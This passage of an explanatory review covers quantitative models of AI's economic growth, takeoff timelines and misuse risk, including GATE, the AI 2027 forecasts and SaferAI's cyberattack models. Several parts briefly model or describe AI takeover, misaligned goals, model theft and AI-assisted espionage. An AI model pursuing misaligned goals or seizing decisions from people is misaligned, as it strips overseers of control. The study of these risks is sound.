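*W* = (average of *T*^ρ over all tasks)^(1/ρ)

*T* is the number of workers on a task. For tasks that AI can do, it includes both humans and digital workers, which are treated as perfect substitutes. For other tasks, it includes only humans. The parameter ρ sets how well a surplus of one task makes up for a shortage of another. In GATE, ρ is always negative, which makes tasks complements. For example, a restaurant with only one waiter can't serve many more dinners by hiring more cooks. The further ρ falls below zero, the more the scarcest tasks limit total output. Economists call this a Baumol effect.

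Output, *Y*, is then

*Y* = *A* × *W*^0.65 × *K*^0.35

where *K* is ordinary capital, such as buildings and machines, and *A* is the general level of technology, which the model holds fixed. The full equation also has a factor for land and natural resources, but by default its exponent is zero and it has no effect.

To see how strong the bottleneck is, suppose AI supplies unlimited digital workers for every task it can do. At the default ρ of −0.65, *W* rises by these multiples, compared with an economy that spreads human workers evenly over all tasks and has no AI:

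| Share of tasks automated | If displaced workers cannot change tasks | If they move freely to the remaining tasks |
|---|---|---|
| 30% | 1.7 | 2.5 |
| 50% | 2.9 | 5.8 |
| 90% | 35 | 345 |

GATE assumes free movement by default. With free movement and ρ at −5, the lowest value in the recommended range, automating half of all tasks multiplies *W* by only 2.3.

### A planner closes the loop

Each year somebody has to divide output among consumption, ordinary capital, AI hardware, hardware research and software research, and to divide effective compute between training and running AI. In GATE a single imaginary planner makes all these choices for the whole world. The planner maximizes the sum over all future years of

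*e*^(−(β − *g*)*t*) × *u*(*c*), with *u*(*c*) = (*c*^(1−η) − 1) / (1 − η)

where *t* is the number of years from the start, *c* is consumption per person, β is the rate at which the planner discounts the future (5% a year), and *g* is population growth (0.25% a year). The function *u* converts consumption into well-being, or utility. Its curvature, η, is about 1.45 by default. The higher η is, the less an extra dollar is worth to somebody who is already rich.

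An acyclic graph with yearly copies of each variable could represent part of this loop, since output in 2026 pays for chips in 2027. But the planner also looks ahead. The best amount to invest in 2025 depends on how productive AI will be in 2035, which in turn depends on the investment made in 2025. Yearly copies can't remove that loop, because one arrow has to run from the future to the past.

GATE solves for all the years together. The program starts with a guess for five independent choices in each of 160 years, or 800 numbers, and calculates the planner's total. It then adjusts all the numbers slightly in whatever direction raises the total, and repeats until it can find no worthwhile improvement. On the resulting path, each year's investment fits the future it helps create. The search can stop at a path that is good but not the best, so the program compares its answer with simpler plans.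 Epoch AI's advice to users who get a surprising result is to change the settings slightly and see whether the result persists.

### Where the numbers came from

Erdil and colleagues justify each default in an appendix. These are among the most important:

| Parameter | Default | Recommended range | Basis |
|---|---|---|---|
| Training compute needed to automate all tasks | 10^36.5 | 10^33 to 10^41 | Ajeya Cotra's report on AI timelines |
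| Part of the distance to that figure over which automation happens | 0.55 | 0.4 to 0.8 | Forecasts that AI could automate many tasks within a decade |
| Share of tasks automated at the start | 10% | 5% to 20% | Spending on computing, and a study of US automation from 1987 to 2017 |
| ρ, complementarity of tasks | −0.65 | −5 to −0.2 | Midpoint of published estimates |
| λ, returns to research spending | 0.14 | 0.0625 to 1 | Progress of the chess program Stockfish, times a factor for how far money buys more research labor |
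| η, curvature of utility | 1.45 | 1 to 6 | A survey of studies of how people spread consumption over time |

The evidence behind the list is uneven. Economists have estimated η thousands of times, while the estimate for the rate of progress in AI software rests largely on one chess program. For the second row, the paper acknowledges that it has "only weak evidence", and it gives the default as 0.52 elsewhere. The midpoint for ρ is slightly off, because the two estimates average −0.69. The first row comes from the report that also supplied four of MTAIR's five anchors, so agreement between GATE and MTAIR on when AI will automate most work would be weaker evidence than agreement between two independent models.

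### 23% growth in 2027

Epoch AI's *GATE* (2025), the post that launched the model, reported that investment in computing could exceed 10% of world output, about 50 times the level at the time, and that growth during the period of automation could be 2 to 20 times the recent average of about 3% a year. Three months later, Potlogea and Ho's *AI and explosive growth redux* (2025) reported that, with the default settings, growth can pass 20% a year when AI can do only 30% of tasks. Growth above 30%, which they call explosive, requires AI that can do 50% to 70% of tasks.

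GATE's default simulation has the world economy growing by 23% in 2027, which Potlogea and Ho themselves consider extremely unlikely. That is nearly seven times the 3.4% that the International Monetary Fund (IMF) forecast for 2027 in July 2026 (Australian Industry Group, 2026). The IMF forecast 3.0% for 2026, after estimated growth of 3.4% in 2025 (Xinhua, *IMF lowers global growth forecast for 2026 to 3.1 pct*, 2026). The official figures do include an effect from AI, which the IMF's *World Economic Outlook Update, July 2026* (2026) describes as demand that lifts the economies of the countries supplying the technology. This demand corresponds to the investment part of GATE's loop.

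The projection for 2027 failed before that year began because it depends on an investment that nobody made. On the default path, the planner puts $25 trillion into AI in 2025, about a quarter of world output. OpenAI's Stargate project, one of the biggest commitments at the time, was $500 billion. Potlogea and Ho suggest several reasons for the gap, including firms' inability to capture all the benefits of their research, fear of regulation, and the unknown cost of automating physical work, but they could not say which was the main one. They still think the result is some evidence that the world invests too little in AI, though it could equally be evidence that the model leaves out something investors can see.

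GATE has three optional settings that make its projections more cautious. One lowers the planner's estimate of what research will achieve, to imitate firms that cannot capture all its benefits. A second makes the planner unsure whether full automation is possible, and the third prevents displaced workers from changing tasks. With all three on, growth is still 12% a year when AI can do 40% of tasks, and becomes explosive around full automation. The research and uncertainty settings together reduce AI's initial share of output from 24% to about 15%.

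### What reviewers made of it

In one of two outside reviews that Epoch AI published, the economist Ben Golub praised the paper's treatment of hardware and software and recommended it for a leading economics journal. His main concern was that GATE holds ρ constant, although the way people and AI complement each other will probably change as AI improves. An AI system that handles routine work today makes an experienced professional more valuable, but a later one might supervise or replace that professional. Golub thought many of the model's qualitative predictions might not hold if ρ changed over time or differed across the economy.

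In Benzell and Fradkin's podcast episode *Techno-prophets try macroeconomics*, two economists objected to using a single number, ρ, for how well any task substitutes for any other, including trimming a hedge and driving a bus. Seth Benzell argued that most pairs of tasks may substitute for each other fairly well, but that the few close complements will hold the economy back. He therefore recommended that users set ρ well below zero.

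Golub also wanted the model to depart from the planner's ideal, for example with taxes and subsidies on investment. A planner who weighs every benefit of research will do more of it than firms that keep only part of the benefit. But research on AI can cause harm that firms don't bear, and Golub mentioned loss of control of weapons, biological hazards and political instability. If these harms are large enough, firms may already be doing too much research. GATE's research setting can't represent this, because its recommended values only make the planner undervalue research.

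Benzell found the planner a confusing way to set the saving rate and would have let users choose the rate directly. Automation on this scale would shift income from workers to owners of capital, who may save a different share of it, and a model with one representative household can't show the effect. Benzell and Andrey Fradkin both put the chance of 20% growth in 2027 at around one in a thousand. Benzell said the easiest way to reach it would be a rebound after much of the economy was destroyed in 2026. Even with the most pessimistic settings the website allowed, he got 10% growth in 2030, and he thought a planning tool should allow for a future without a takeoff. Fradkin still found GATE useful as a bridge between technologists and economists, because it makes the technologists' assumptions clear enough to argue about.

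In *Comments from Ryan*, the AI safety researcher Ryan Greenblatt argued that the model's projections were too slow. He thought the way it handles software research and chip production effectively ignores superhuman performance, which he called a fatal assumption. AI systems that think faster and better than people might speed up research far more than extra spending alone could, or find ways to build chips without today's supply chain. When he ran the 95th-percentile scenario, it was much less aggressive than his own median expectation.

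Potlogea and Ho reply that criticism of GATE comes from both directions. They accept that it leaves out robots, market power and the slow spread of new technology, and also AI's contribution to general scientific progress. The model does not allow for rapid improvement in software alone, without enormous economic growth. They were reluctant to keep adding bottlenecks until the results looked reasonable, because a model tuned this way would only reproduce what its builders already believed. They conclude that nobody should be very confident either that explosive growth will happen or that it won't.

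GATE could be much too fast for 2027 and too slow for the years after that. Benzell and Fradkin mostly dispute its projections for the next few years, when factories, robots and habits would have to change faster than seems possible. Greenblatt's objection that GATE is too slow is strongest for later years, once AI is better at research than people are. Criticism from both sides doesn't show that the model is about right, because the errors need not cancel.

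### Adding the risk of extinction

Economists can build the harms Golub mentioned into a growth model by multiplying each year's utility by the probability that people are still alive to enjoy it. Growiec and Prettner (2026), in *The Economics of p(doom)*, have a planner maximize the sum over time of

*e*^(−*rt*) × *u*(*c*) × *M*

where *r* is the discount rate, *u* is the same utility function as in GATE, and *M* is the probability that humanity has survived to time *t*. With a constant 1% chance of extinction each year, for example, *M* is about 0.61 after 50 years. The yearly chance can also rise with consumption, which makes growth itself dangerous.

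They obtain the overall risk from a tree with four probabilities: that AI able to outperform people at every economically valuable task arrives (*p*₁), that it takes over the main decisions (*p*₂), that its goals are misaligned (*p*₃), and that, if its goals start out well aligned, it cannot adapt them when circumstances change (*p*₄). The probability of extinction or permanent disempowerment is

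*p*₁*p*₂*p*₃ + *p*₁*p*₂(1 − *p*₃)*p*₄

If all four are 0.5, this comes to 0.125 + 0.0625, or about 19%. Growiec and Prettner know of no expert estimates of the four numbers and use invented values only as illustrations. They ask how much of the risk a planner should accept in return for faster growth, and do not forecast the risk itself.

In the simplest case, consumption grows by 1.75% a year without a takeover. With one, it grows by 30% a year, unless the AI is misaligned and everybody dies immediately. If *V*₀ is total utility on the slow path and *V*₁ is total utility on the fast path, the highest acceptable chance of extinction is

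1 − *V*₀ / *V*₁

With a discount rate of 3%, the answer depends enormously on the curvature of utility:

| Curvature η | Highest acceptable chance of immediate extinction |
|---|---|
| 1 | 45% |
| 1.5 | 0.28% |
| 2 | 0.001% |

(The paper's text gives the middle figure as 0.0028%, but its table gives a probability of 0.0028, which is 0.28%.) When η is 1 or less, utility has no upper limit, so enough growth can make up for a large risk. When η is above 1, utility can never exceed 1/(η − 1). At η = 1.5 the limit is 2, and a person already close to it would lose far more by dying than they could gain from any amount of wealth. Growiec and Prettner prefer values above 1 because most studies of individual behavior find them, but warn that a person's willingness to spread consumption over time may be a poor guide to how humanity should treat extinction.

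The result also depends on how close utility already is to its ceiling. Growiec and Prettner measure consumption in multiples of a minimum at which life is worth no more than death, and their published figures imply that present consumption is about 47,000 times that minimum. At η = 1.5, this puts utility at 99.5% of its ceiling. If present consumption were only 20 times the minimum, the acceptable chance of extinction under the same formula would be 14% instead of 0.28%. In GATE, adding a constant to utility in every year leaves the best plan unchanged, so it doesn't matter which level of consumption is given zero utility. Once extinction is possible, that choice matters because it determines how much people have to lose.

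GATE's default η of 1.45 is close to 1.5, so adding a survival term could make the planner refuse to build AI instead of spending a quarter of world output on it. But the two models differ on when growth speeds up. Growiec and Prettner assume that very fast growth requires full automation and an AI takeover, because slow human decisions would otherwise hold it back. In GATE, growth passes 20% while people still do most tasks. A combined model would need an assumption about how much danger comes with that earlier growth.

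GATE would also need a way to reduce the danger. Growiec and Prettner describe earlier work in which the yearly chance of extinction rises with consumption but falls with the amount of "safety goods" that society accumulates. In GATE, investment in safety goods would be a sixth use of output, competing with consumption and the four existing kinds of investment.

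## Forecasts of AI progress assembled from separate parts

Two years before GATE appeared, Tom Davidson (2023) modeled a similar loop in *What a compute-centric framework says about AI takeoff speeds*, a report for the grantmaker Open Philanthropy. He used it to answer the narrower question of how quickly AI will go from doing a modest share of human work to doing all of it. His approach follows Ajeya Cotra's report on AI timelines. MTAIR and GATE also use numbers from Cotra's report.

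Davidson's model needs two guesses to start: how much effective compute it takes to train an AI system that can do every task, and how much less is enough for one that can do 20% of tasks. It then repeats three steps:

1. Use effective compute to find the share of tasks that AI can do.
2. Give AI that share of the work in hardware and software research, and add the human researchers and the computing power available for experiments.
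3. Convert this research effort into better technology, which raises effective compute. As in GATE, improvements get harder to find.

Suppose, with invented numbers, that full automation takes 10,000 times as much effective compute as 20% automation, and that effective compute grows tenfold a year. The transition then takes four years. If AI's help with research raises growth to a hundredfold a year once the transition is half complete, the second half takes one year instead of two, and the whole transition takes three years.

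Astral Codex Ten's *Davidson on Takeoff Speeds*, a blogger's guide to the model, gives Davidson's estimate as about three years from the automation of 20% of jobs, weighted by economic value, to the automation of 100%. AI far better than people would follow within another year. With Davidson's settings, the model predicts full automation in 2040. According to the AI Futures Project's *AI Futures Model* (2025), computing power and algorithms have since improved faster than he expected, and Davidson's model gives dates in the late 2020s or early 2030s with newer data. Readers can try their own settings on a website that accompanies Epoch AI's *An Interactive Model of AI Takeoff Speeds*.

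### The supplements behind AI 2027

Davidson's model calculates the date and the speed of takeoff in the same run. *AI 2027*, a month-by-month story that the AI Futures Project published in April 2025, relied on separate forecasts for the two. Daniel Kokotajlo had founded the group after leaving OpenAI in 2024. Its story follows a fictional company, OpenBrain, to superintelligence and has two endings. Five research supplements, which the AI 2027 website summarizes, support the plot:

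| Supplement | What it supplied to the story |
|---|---|
| Compute | AI trained with 1,000 times the computing power of GPT-4, and hundreds of thousands of AI research assistants at work by 2027 |
| Timelines | AI with superhuman coding ability in 2027 |
| Takeoff | Superintelligence in 2028, about a year later |
| AI goals | AI systems whose goals differ from those their developers intended |
| Security | Stolen AI models and leaked research secrets |

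The timelines and takeoff forecasts are the most closely linked, because the first ends and the second begins at a milestone called the superhuman coder. *Timelines Forecast* (Lifland and Jurkovic, 2025) defines this as an AI system with which a company could, using 5% of its computing budget, run 30 times as many agents as it has human research engineers, with each agent finishing coding tasks 30 times as fast as the company's best engineer.

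The timelines forecast ends on the date this system arrives, and the takeoff forecast begins there. The takeoff forecast estimates how long human researchers would need, without AI, to reach the next milestone, an AI that surpasses them at research as a whole. It then shortens that time according to how much the AI available at that point speeds up the work, and repeats the procedure for each later milestone. If humans would need four years without AI, and AI made progress eight times as fast throughout, the step would take six months.

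The milestone covers writing code for experiments but not "research taste", the ability to choose good experiments and learn from them, which the takeoff forecast also depends on. Eli Lifland and Nikola Jurkovic expected the first superhuman coder to have at least the taste of a median researcher at a leading company, but did not include this in the definition. A system could therefore meet the definition, ending the timelines forecast, but be a worse researcher than the takeoff forecast assumes.

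The takeoff forecast also fed into the timelines forecast. AI speeds up research before the superhuman coder arrives, so the timelines simulation needs an estimate of how large the speedup will be by then. Lifland based his estimate on the takeoff forecast, with a median of 8.5 times the normal pace of algorithmic progress and an 80% interval from 2.5 to 40. If the takeoff forecast overestimated the speedup, the predicted takeoff would be too fast and would also start too early.

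In the story, the superhuman coder arrives in 2027, although the forecasters' overall medians were later: 2030 for Lifland, 2028 for Jurkovic, and 2033 for a group of professional forecasters at FutureSearch. They defended 2027 as one of the most likely single years. A story has to choose one date, but choosing 2027 leaves out the long delays that the forecasters also considered possible.

### How the timelines forecast reached its dates

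The simpler of two timelines models extends a trend in AI "time horizons" measured by METR, an organization that tests AI systems. A time horizon is the length of task, in human working time, that an AI system completes at a given success rate. The best public system in March 2025 had a horizon of 15 minutes at 80% success. Lifland's median guess was that a superhuman coder would need a horizon of ten working years, or 20,000 hours. That is 80,000 times as long, or about 16.3 doublings.

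At a steady 4.5 months per doubling, this would take 73 months. But Lifland and Jurkovic gave 45% and 40% probability to a "superexponential" trend in which each doubling takes 10% less time than the last. The time needed for *n* doublings is then

4.5 × (1 − 0.9^*n*) / 0.1 months

which comes to 37 months for 16.3 doublings. The simulation adds time for making the system cheap and fast enough, subtracts the delay between a company's private systems and its public ones, and shortens the result because AI speeds up research along the way.

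Lifland gave more weight to the second model, "benchmarks and gaps". It starts when AI reaches the level of the best humans on RE-Bench, a set of AI research tasks, and adds the time needed to overcome specific weaknesses. At the 2024 pace of progress, Lifland's median estimates included 18 months to handle month-long projects, 3 months for large codebases, and 6 months for working without ready-made tests. Another 5.5 months covered anything the forecasters had not thought of. These are mostly personal estimates. The FutureSearch forecasters gave 11 months for large codebases and 18 months for working without ready-made tests.

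### What titotal found in the code

The computational physicist titotal (2025), in *A deep critique of AI 2027's bad timeline models*, objected first to the superexponential curve. As *n* grows, 0.9^*n* shrinks toward zero, so the formula can never give more than 4.5 / 0.1 = 45 months. The time horizon becomes infinite at that point, however short it was at the start. Using Lifland's threshold, and leaving out the later adjustments, the formula gives these times:

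| Starting time horizon | Steady doubling | Each doubling 10% faster |
|---|---|---|
| 15 minutes | 73 months | 37 months |
| 15 nanoseconds | 234 months | 45 months |

Making the first AI system's time horizon 60 billion times shorter delays the superhuman coder by only eight months on the faster curve. A Reddit user had tried a starting horizon of 15 nanoseconds in the full simulation, and the most likely date was still in 2026. The median moved to 2035, presumably because the simulation also includes slower curves. Lifland replied that anyone who starts with a much shorter horizon should also lower the probability of superexponential growth at that point. This is reasonable advice, but users of the original simulation had to make that change themselves.

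METR's 11 data points were too few to determine the shape of the curve. When titotal fitted two curves to them, each with three adjustable parameters, both matched the past almost equally well. One reached infinity by 2030, while the other gave a horizon of a few months at that date. The model's treatment of AI's help with research seemed to match the past less well. Run backward, the model implied that AI progress was 66% faster in 2025 than in 2022, whereas Jurkovic thought AI tools had sped up algorithmic progress by 3% to 30%.

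The code also differed from what a reader of the supplement might expect. The curve that Lifland and Jurkovic fitted to past RE-Bench scores put human-level performance between early 2026 and early 2027, but the simulation did not use it. Instead, the forecasters entered their own ranges, and Lifland's ran from September 2025 to January 2031. At first titotal called the supplement's description false, then withdrew the word after finding the ranges in a table, but still thought the text misleading.

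A graph that the team had shared as the forecast's prediction did not come from the model. According to its caption, each doubling was 15% easier than the last, while the model used 10%. Members of the team had plotted new AI systems against this graph and treated the match as weak evidence for the forecast.

### Replies and corrections

Lifland, replying for himself and Kokotajlo, agreed that the graph did not represent the model and paid titotal a $500 bounty for finding mistakes. He dropped one argument for superexponential growth and accepted that RE-Bench might not belong in the model. But he defended adjusting estimates by judgment, arguing that a forecast of advanced AI cannot rely only on measured trends. He also thought a flawed model was worth publishing if no better one was available, and still considered a superhuman coder by 2027 a serious possibility.

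Lifland had a good reply to one objection about the RE-Bench curve. When titotal let the data determine the highest possible score, the fitted ceiling was close to what AI had already achieved. Lifland pointed out that known solutions score much higher. His broader defense of using judgment is harder to assess. Forecasters have to guess at quantities nobody has measured, but a simulation built on guesses gives much weaker evidence than a casual reader may infer from its graphs.

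Lifland revised both models in May 2025, before titotal published, after suggestions from another critic, Peter Johnson. His median forecast for the arrival of a superhuman coder moved from August 2027 to February 2029 in the time-horizon model, and from December 2028 to March 2030 in the other. The largest correction accounted for software improvements getting harder to find. Another error, found in December, had made the median about nine months too early. For AI that speeds up algorithmic progress 1.1 times at the start and 8.5 times at the end, the code calculated a speedup of 3.06 halfway through instead of 1.87.

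### One calculation for timelines and takeoff

In December 2025 the AI Futures Project replaced the two forecasts with the AI Futures Model, which uses the same formulas from the present to superintelligence. It tracks two abilities, coding and research taste. Better coding lets a company run experiments faster, and better taste makes each experiment more valuable. These abilities, together with computing power and human labor, determine how fast software improves, and better software raises both abilities.

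The main milestones are now points along a continuous path. An Automated Coder is an AI that a leading company would rather keep than its entire human programming staff. A Superhuman AI Researcher can replace the human researchers too. The model uses METR's time horizons to set the effective compute needed for an Automated Coder, and research taste matters more after that milestone.

The new model removed several inconsistencies between the earlier timelines and takeoff models. The April 2025 timelines model left out diminishing returns to software research, while the takeoff model had a parameter for them. In the timelines model, growth in computing power accounted for half of AI progress, but the takeoff model held computing power constant once the superhuman coder arrived. The new model treats both factors the same way throughout. It also calculates AI's effect on research at every stage,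 so nobody has to estimate the effect in one forecast and copy it into the other.

With Lifland's median settings, the new model put the superhuman coder in December 2031, five years later than the superexponential version of the old time-horizon model. The AI Futures Project attributes about two of those years to AI's help with research having a smaller effect. New parameter values, slower growth in computing power and staff, and the need for computing power to run experiments account for about a year each. Most of the delay came from changes to the model rather than from new evidence about AI.

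Takeoff is also slower in the new model. In the old model, each doubling of AI's effect on research took about 0.7 times as long as the one before. If the first took three months, infinitely many doublings would take 3 / (1 − 0.7) = 10 months. In the new model's median case, each doubling takes 1.2 times as long as the last if only research taste improves, so a rapid takeoff also requires more computing power or better coding. But the ratio is very uncertain, falling below 1 in 38% of simulations and below 0.7 in 17%.

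A single calculation can also show how the date and speed are related. Among simulations that reach a superhuman coder in 2027, 35% have a ratio below the old model's value, about twice the share among all simulations. For someone who gives that early date a 10% chance, the chance of both it and such a fast takeoff is therefore 3.5%, compared with 1.7% if the two were treated as independent. Kokotajlo is not sure the relationship is right, because a later takeoff would start with far more computing power already in place.

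The new model is still weak at translating skill at AI research into general ability, a step its authors describe as very rough. *I don’t expect superintelligence in 2027* (Tadepalli, 2026) argues that this step is where people who expect slower progress disagree most. An AI that surpasses every AI researcher might still need data from other fields that is slow to collect, and evidence that AI research is accelerating does not show how long collecting it would take.

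### How the dates moved in 2026

The forecasters adjust the model's output by judgment, and their medians for the Automated Coder moved earlier during 2026:

| Forecast published | Kokotajlo | Lifland |
|---|---|---|
| December 2025 | Late 2029 | Early 2032 |
| April 2026 | Mid-2028 | Mid-2030 |
| August 2026 | November 2027 | January 2030 |

The AI Futures Project's *Q1 2026 Timelines Update* (2026) attributes the first move mainly to faster growth in METR's time horizons. Kokotajlo also lowered his estimate of the time horizon an Automated Coder would need, from three years to one, because the new model Claude Opus 4.6 had impressed him.

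By August the team had less confidence in time horizons as a guide. *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update* (Lifland, Kokotajlo and Halstead, 2026) added two other methods of estimating when the Automated Coder will arrive, one based on how much AI speeds up programmers and the other on AI companies' revenue. All three methods gave similar dates, which Kokotajlo took as a reason for more confidence. But the same people chose the settings for all three, and they acknowledged that they might have been unconsciously biased toward their existing views.

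The team also compares events with the original story. *Grading AI 2027’s 2025 Predictions* (Lifland and Kokotajlo, 2026) found that measurable progress was running at about 65% of the story's pace, and the August update raised this figure to between 70% and 90%.

In November METR estimated that Anthropic was making AI progress about twice as fast as its historical rate, and guessed that about 80% of the acceleration came from AI. In *Q3.5 Timelines Update*, Lifland, Halstead and colleagues (2026) calculated from this that AI was speeding up progress by a factor of 1.7, which put this measure five months ahead of the story. They now all expect a Superhuman AI Researcher in 2027, and give a 35% to 65% chance that AI able to do all white-collar work will arrive before 2028.

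Three months earlier, the team's model had given less than a 4% chance to a speedup that large by November, even with Kokotajlo's settings, the most aggressive in the team. The team then kept only the simulations that matched METR's estimate, and these gave a median of February 2027 for the Superhuman AI Researcher. A simple extrapolation of research taste gave July or September. Selecting runs this way is a sensible use of new evidence if only the model's settings were wrong, but any error in the model's structure would remain in the selected runs. The team had not yet worked out why its forecast had missed.

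### Governments and stolen models

All these dates assume that nobody deliberately slows AI down. The April 2025 timelines forecast excluded government action and voluntary pauses before the superhuman coder arrives. Yet Astral Codex Ten's *Introducing AI 2027* recounts that the US government "wakes up" to AI in early 2027 in the story, and government policy decides which ending follows. The team later acknowledged that it hadn't made clear whether its forecasts allowed for a slowdown. Since August 2026 it has forecast how soon each milestone would arrive if development went as fast as technically possible.

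The August version of the model simulates the training of each leading system, so it can show how a policy that cuts computing power would delay progress. But the user has to specify the cut. The model does not estimate whether a government would impose one, or whether faster progress would make a government more likely to act.

The model also leaves out theft. It tracks only the leading company, so it cannot show what happens when a rival obtains that company's work and catches up. Lifland and colleagues warn that China could probably steal the method for training a Superhuman AI Researcher, and perhaps the AI itself, but this warning is part of their written argument for a pause, not a result of the model.

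Some of the story's strategic predictions have already failed. In the story, China merges its AI projects by mid-2026, but by August 2026 the AI Futures Project had seen no sign of this. The team also doubted that leading companies were as secure as OpenBrain is in the story. Neither failure changed the forecast dates, because the model has no variable for China's AI program or a company's security.

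## Models that run from an AI system's abilities to a specified harm

Since 2025, several groups have built models that are narrower than MTAIR, GATE or the AI 2027 forecasts. They start from what an AI system can do and end with one specified harm, such as the money that companies lose to cyberattacks in a year. These models connect test results to the behavior of attackers, the state of defenses and economic loss. *CENTRY* (2026), for example, defines AI risk as the expected amount of harm from a system's behavior over a set period. By that definition, the risk can change when deployment conditions change, even if the system stays the same, so tests of the system alone cannot measure it.

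### Why regulation created a demand for them

Large AI companies have published safety frameworks that mostly set limits on abilities. If a model can do a certain dangerous thing, the company promises extra safeguards. *Toward Risk Thresholds for AI-Enabled Cyber Threats* (Jackson, Raman and colleagues, 2026) reviewed the limits on cyberattack abilities and found that they were usually yes-or-no cutoffs without probabilities, and often relied on undefined words such as "meaningful" and "significant". An early version of OpenAI's framework suggested that a model might count as high-risk if it more than doubled an operator's productivity on key tasks, but OpenAI later removed that number.

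The European Union's AI Act goes further, requiring providers of the most advanced general-purpose models to deal with "systemic" risks. A voluntary code of practice published in July 2025 describes how they can comply. CSET, a research center at Georgetown University, considers the code's safety chapter the clearest statement so far of what the EU expects. According to artificialintelligenceact.eu's *Overview of the Code of Practice* (2025), the Act's rules for these models took effect in August 2025, and the European Commission could enforce them from August 2026.

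To follow the code, companies have to model systemic risks with "state of the art" methods, but the code does not define them, as Jackson and colleagues point out in their workshop report on open problems. Under the code's *Safety and Security Chapter* (2025), companies will often have to match at least the state of the art, unless a less advanced method can conclusively rule out the risk. The workshop report finds no consensus on what the standard should be, and its authors include people behind all three of the frameworks described below.

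US state laws create a similar demand. California's SB 53 requires developers to assess the risk that their models contribute to events causing more than 50 deaths or over $1 billion in damage, and New York's RAISE Act requires safety frameworks that address severe harms.

### SaferAI's six steps

*A Methodology for Quantitative AI Risk Modeling* (Murray, Barrett and colleagues, 2025) describes a six-step method developed at SaferAI. The first step is to choose scenarios, each combining a type of attacker, a type of target and a method of attack. For cyberattacks, the paper's suggested lists give 560 combinations, so modelers keep a small number that are plausible, have mostly been common in the past, and are likely to change if attackers use AI.

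The second step divides each scenario into four factors: the number of attackers, the attempts each makes per year, the probability that an attempt succeeds, and the damage from a success. Their product is the expected yearly harm. The third step sets a baseline, the value of each factor in a world where attackers get no real help from AI. Modelers base it mainly on past incidents and then ask a specialist to check it. As a test, the team planted false estimates for three of twelve probabilities, and the specialist objected to all three. This suggests that the check can catch large errors, though only one specialist was tested.

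In the fourth step, modelers choose benchmarks (standard sets of test tasks) as evidence of what an AI system can do. In the fifth, experts estimate how each factor would change if attackers had an AI system that could solve tasks up to a given difficulty. In the last step, a Monte Carlo simulation combines the estimates.

An example with invented numbers shows how the factors combine:

| Factor | Without AI | With AI | Share of the increase |
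|---|---|---|---|
| Attackers | 50 | 60 | 19% |
| Attempts per attacker per year | 10 | 12 | 19% |
| Probability of success | 4% | 6% | 43% |
| Damage per success | $500,000 | $600,000 | 19% |
| Expected yearly harm | $10 million | $25.9 million | |

Together, the four modest changes multiply the harm by 1.2 × 1.2 × 1.5 × 1.2, or about 2.6. The added harm is called uplift. Because the factors multiply, SaferAI's researchers use logarithms to divide the uplift among them. The share for the probability of success is log 1.5 / log 2.592, or 43%.

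An attack fails if any necessary step fails, so its probability of success is the product of each step's probability of working, given that the earlier steps worked. With ten steps at 80% each, the attack succeeds 11% of the time. If AI raises each step to 85%, it succeeds 20% of the time. Some steps offer alternative routes. An OR gate models an attacker who can try them all, and the method adds a "CHOICE" gate for attackers who can try only one. If two independent routes work with probabilities of 0.3 and 0.4, an attacker limited to one route has at best a 0.4 probability of success, while an OR gate would give 0.58.

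To save the experts' time, the method leaves out AI's effect on most steps that already succeed at least 85% of the time. Leaving out the effect on one step can omit an increase of at most 18% in the final figure, since 1 / 0.85 is about 1.18. With three such steps, the omitted increase could reach 63%.

### What the nine cyberattack models found

*Toward Quantitative Modeling of Cybersecurity Risks Due to AI Misuse* (Murray, Quarks and colleagues, 2025) applied the method to nine scenarios, from phishing by amateurs to espionage by the most capable states. Human experts estimated the effect of AI in only one scenario, and language models simulated experts for the other eight.

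For each factor that depends on AI, the models use only one test result, the hardest task that the AI system can complete on either Cybench or BountyBench. Cybench consists of 40 hacking-competition puzzles, and BountyBench consists of 40 real software flaws. The team considered about two dozen benchmarks but rejected most of them, often because they used multiple-choice questions or relied on an AI system for scoring.

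Neither benchmark tests the manipulation of people, so scores on technical hacking tasks served as a proxy for that ability too. Yet amateur phishing showed the largest uplift from the AI systems of the time. The simulated experts attributed this to AI's skill at writing personalized emails and gathering information about targets, which the benchmarks were not designed to measure. The finding about phishing may well be right, but it is based more on the simulated experts' general knowledge than on the test scores.

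*Evaluating Human-AI Safety* (2026) proposes running trials to measure how much AI helps people with harmful tasks, then training a statistical model to predict the results from benchmark scores. After a small update to an AI system, researchers would run only the cheap benchmarks, adding new trials as spot checks or when the forecast passes a set limit. This method could replace expert judgment about whether an attempt succeeds, but trials with recruited volunteers can't show how many criminals will try.

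In seven of the nine cyber models, expected harm was higher with the AI of October 2025 than without AI. It was higher still with a hypothetical system that could reliably complete all the benchmark tasks, which is probably a better guide to today's systems. No single factor explained the increase across scenarios, and the number of attempts per attacker was never the main factor. AI did not consistently help weak attackers more than strong ones. Two pairs of scenarios tested whether AI would let attackers move on to larger targets, and the results were mixed.

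In the other two models, espionage and ransomware against large companies, AI *reduced* the expected harm. The simulated experts thought that AI tools would sometimes mislead attackers or get in their way. But part of the reduction came from how the estimates were combined. For quantities such as damage, the study uses a distribution whose average is

(*a* + 4*m* + *b*) / 6

where *m* is the most likely value and *a* and *b* are the ends of the range. Suppose that without AI the most likely damage is $10 million and the range runs from $1 million to $100 million. The average is $23.5 million. If a simulated expert keeps the $10 million but gives a range of $5 million to $20 million, the average falls to $10.8 million. Expected damage has dropped by more than half, although the expert's best guess has not changed. Murray and colleagues noticed that the simulated experts often gave narrower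 and more symmetric ranges than the baseline had.

There is also some evidence against the explanation that AI is a hindrance. In November 2025 Anthropic reported that a Chinese state-sponsored group had used AI to carry out 80% to 90% of the tactical work in an espionage campaign. A skilled group would be very unlikely to give AI so much of the work if it were mainly a hindrance, though this doesn't show that AI increased the damage.

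### How wide the uncertainty is

In almost every model, the range of results widened as the AI became more capable. Only one scenario, ransomware against small companies, had estimates from both human and simulated experts. The human experts' estimates implied a much larger increase in harm, in places more than ten times as large. The two groups' probabilities differed by less than 6% on average, but the simulated experts' figures for quantities such as the number of attackers were up to 70% lower. If all three quantities were 70% lower, their product would be 0.3³, or 2.7%, of the human figure.

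The human estimates were also very lopsided. At least three quarters of the simulated results were below the average, which was pulled up by a minority of very high ones. Murray and colleagues advise against basing decisions on the exact numbers, but think the models can help people compare risks and set priorities. Even those comparisons deserve caution, because eight of the nine models rely entirely on simulated experts to estimate the effect of AI.

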